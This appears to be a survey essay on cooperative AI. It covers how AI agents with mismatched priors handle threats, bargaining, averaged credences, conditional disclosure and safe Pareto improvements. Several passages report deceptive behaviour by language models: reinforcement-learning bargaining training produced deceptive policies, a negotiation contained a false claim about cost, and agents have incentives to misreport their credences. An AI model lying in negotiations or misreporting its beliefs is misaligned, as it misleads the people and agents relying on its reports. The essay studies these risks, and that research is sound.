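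The method works poorly with little data. If the record contains a single refused threat, which the threatener carried out, the best-fitting credence is 1. The developers could add a penalty for extreme credences, but this would work like a prior, and they would have to agree on it too. They would also have to agree on which earlier agents count as similar. A threatener that knows the procedure has an extra reason to carry out its threats, because each threat it carries out raises the credence that the next target must use.

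More data doesn't help to choose between hypotheses that fit it equally well. Suppose all the earlier threats were public. One hypothesis is that a quarter of the threateners were committed. Another is that none were, but a quarter carried out their threats to impress the onlookers. The loss function gives both the same score. In a private confrontation, though, the first implies a credence of 0.25 that the threatener is committed, which is above the target's threshold, and the second implies a credence of zero. The developers need another rule to choose between the hypotheses, and agents that choose differently end up in the situation in Clifton's example. Clifton gives mistaken beliefs about who is bluffing as one way catastrophic conflict can start, and here shared data would not correct those beliefs.

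### Averaging what agents report

The agents could instead report their credences and act on the average. Clifton points out that the target would want to understate its credence. The threatener has the opposite incentive. If the target reports 0 and the threatener reports 1, the average is 0.5 whatever they believe, and the target always gives in.

Language models can misreport in this way. *Used Car Salesbots?* reports that using reinforcement learning to train for success in bargaining produced deceptive policies in several training set-ups. *Who Should Know What?* includes a negotiation between a GPT-5.1 buyer and a Claude Sonnet 5 seller that contains a false claim about cost.

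Averaging credences can go wrong even if everyone is honest. Mongin describes an urn in which few of the balls are white, say one in ten. Ann and Bob each draw a ball in private and put it back. They then report how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even, which means zero or two. Someone who drew a white ball thinks the other probably didn't, and reports 0.1. If both report 0.1, the average is also 0.1, but the two reports together show that both drew white, so the number is certainly even. Averaging works for differences between priors, but it can discard private evidence when the credences also reflect it.

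Clifton (2021), in *Collaborative game specification*, develops a version with some protection against lying, for agents that may disagree about the whole game, including its payoffs. His example is Chicken, in which each player can give way or go ahead, and it is a disaster if both go ahead. Each agent has its own noisy estimate of the payoffs and uses it to work out who should give way. A quarter of the time, each concludes that the other should give way, so both go ahead and crash.

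Under Clifton's procedure, the agents report their estimates, average them and follow the solution of the averaged game. But if the two reports are too far apart, they refuse to combine them and go back to their own estimates. This discourages large lies, because a large lie is likely to cause a refusal. But honest agents sometimes refuse too, and are most likely to when their estimates differ most, which is when they most need the procedure.

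Clifton accepts that developers would still have to coordinate on a prior and an equilibrium to train such agents. The procedure could also make matters worse, because the agents might settle on a model in which conflict is part of the solution, or training might encourage them to maximise expected utility in situations where that is dangerous.

### Showing private information under conditions

A common prior matters less if the agents can show each other what they know. Agents often refuse because the information could hurt them in other ways. Di Giovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, describe two countries on the verge of war, where only the second knows whether its army is strong. Inspectors could find out, but they would also find a weak point in the second country's defences, which the first could then attack, so the second country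 keeps them out. If the first country thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it offers too little to keep the peace, and the second country fights if its army is strong.

Di Giovanni and Clifton's solution is to make disclosure conditional. Each side hands its decisions to a device that can examine the other side's device. The second country's device admits the inspectors only if the first country's device will certainly not exploit what they find. Otherwise it reveals nothing and punishes the first country. Di Giovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support any feasible outcome that gives each type at least as much as it could expect under punishment, including outcomes with no waste.

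The simplest such device is a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, consider this too fragile because agents from different developers will have different code. They describe a more flexible program that cooperates outright 1% of the time and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its action. When two of these programs interact, each simulation runs another simulation until one cooperates without simulating further, and all the earlier ones then cooperate too. Di Giovanni and Clifton extend this idea to private information.

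They acknowledge that current systems lack the abilities the theory requires. The theory also assumes a common prior. Once both sides have disclosed their types, the prior no longer affects what they should do, but it still affects whether they want to take part. If their priors differ, each side could expect to do so well under punishment that no agreement would satisfy both, as happened with the plaintiff and the defendant.

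Disclosure also doesn't protect a target from threats. If the threatener can prove that it is committed, the target gives in and loses 2. The target would do better to show that its own credence is 0.1, which would stop the threat. But a target with a credence of 0.3 would also want to appear to have a credence of 0.1, so the threatener needs proof. Neural networks may not contain any single number that could serve as that proof.

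### Rules that work whatever the agents believe

Some rules work even when agents don't agree about priors. Robert Wilson argued in 1987 that game theory would become more useful as it relied less on common knowledge. In 2005, Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris studied when a rule can work whatever agents believe about each other, including their beliefs about each other's beliefs. In a large class of problems, such a rule has to give each agent a reason to be honest even if that agent knew all the others' types, provided the others are honest too.

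A fixed price is a simple example. Suppose the price of the machine is 55, and the buyer and seller each say only whether they accept. A seller whose lowest price is 40 should accept and one whose lowest price is 70 should refuse, whatever they think about the buyer. *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (2023) studies bargaining rules of this kind, under which neither the decision to take part nor the reported value depends on an agent's prior. It finds that exactly one such rule also meets its other conditions, which include leaving nobody worse off than without a deal.

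A fixed price prevents some trades that would benefit both sides. At a price of 55, the seller who wants at least 70 keeps a machine that is worth 100 to the buyer. A price of 80 would suit both types of seller but exclude a buyer who values the machine at 75. Some loss is generally unavoidable even with a common prior. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when both sides have private information, no voluntary trading rule that makes honesty worthwhile can guarantee every mutually beneficial trade without an outside subsidy. Whoever sets the price also needs an opinion about likely buyers and sellers to set it well.

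Rules can also make differences between priors matter less. Yildiz's survey describes 2007 work by Andreoni and Madoff on courts that award all or nothing. Suppose the judge could instead award a share of the claim based on the strength of the case, and the plaintiff then expects 60 while the defendant expects 45. They now disagree by 15 instead of 30, which is less than the 20 a trial would cost, so they can settle.

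These rules still depend on agents recognizing their own interests. In the experiments in *Who Should Know What?*, Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes tried to accept deals that would have left it worse off than no deal, although it knew its own value or cost. This happened in 8 negotiations when it knew least about the other side, in 5 when it had coarse information and in none when it had full information. Safeguards blocked all 13 attempts.

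A threatener has no reason to accept a rule that would stop it from making profitable threats, but it might accept a safe Pareto improvement, which Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed. A safe Pareto improvement changes the situation so that everyone ends up at least as well off as before, however the agents would have behaved. Suppose the target's developer makes its agent treat the deletion of a worthless file as exactly as bad as the real damage, and the threatener's agent agrees to threaten the file instead. If the threatener wrongly expects a credence of 0.3, it still makes the threat and the target still refuses. Their beliefs remain mismatched, but the threatener deletes the file instead of doing real damage.

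For this to work, each agent must treat the substitute exactly as it would have treated the original. If the target doesn't mind losing the file, the threatener will go back to threatening real damage. If the threatener is more willing to delete the file than to do real damage, it will make more threats than before. Each side therefore needs well-founded beliefs about how the other's agent works, which is also private information. Clifton also notes that the technique seems to require a shared, explicit model of the game.

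### Coordination or robustness

Rohin Shah thought it was misleading to talk about priors and equilibria. In his view, the difficulty is that an agent's best action depends on who its partner is, and the agent may not know that. He thought that if even one agent knows its partner, results should be fairly good, and in a deterministic setting nobody ever carries out a threat. He also thought that if developers can coordinate well enough to match their agents' priors exactly, they might as well deploy a single agent. He worried that the formal framing would encourage solutions that depend on perfectly rational agents and fail with real ones.

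Clifton replied that developers can coordinate on a few critical features of their agents, so that the agents know who they are dealing with. Clifton also thought the formal framing was useful because it shows that careful Bayesian reasoning doesn't solve the problem. Shah accepted this as one benefit.

Michael Dennis answered that a world with many agents may be unavoidable, and may even be better than a world with one, because it has no single point of failure and doesn't concentrate power. Developers could then agree on some things in advance but not on every situation their agents might meet. Dennis thought that work was needed both on coordinating on priors and on coping when coordination has failed.

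Shah's description fits the threat example well, since a threatener that knew the target's credence would make no threat. It fits the lawsuit badly, because the plaintiff and the defendant waste 20 over a disagreement about the judge, even though they know everything relevant about each other. A different kind of court might solve that problem, but better knowledge of each other can't.

Robustness also has different effects on the two sides of a threat. A threatener that gains 2 from success and loses 8 by carrying out its threat should make the threat only if it is more than 80% sure that the target will give in. If it takes its own uncertainty seriously, it will make fewer threats, which makes everyone safer. But a target that gives in, just to be safe, at a credence of 0.1 that the threat will be carried out becomes worth threatening as soon as others find out.

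One could also make it harder for agents to bind themselves. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) lists extortion and mistaken commitments among the dangers of interactions between advanced agents, and suggests research on limiting agents' power to commit and on keeping humans in the loop. A threatener that could still back down after a refusal would not have to carry out a threat it had made by mistake. However, conditional disclosure also depends on binding commitments, so a general limit would rule out some of the remedies too.

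Uncertainty about another agent can be a reason to coordinate with it. Clifton speculates that a threatener might have a prior over the target's possible credences and see a serious chance that the target's credence falls below the threshold. The threatener might then prefer to agree on a common prior with the target before making any threat. Clifton leaves open how an agent should decide when to do this.
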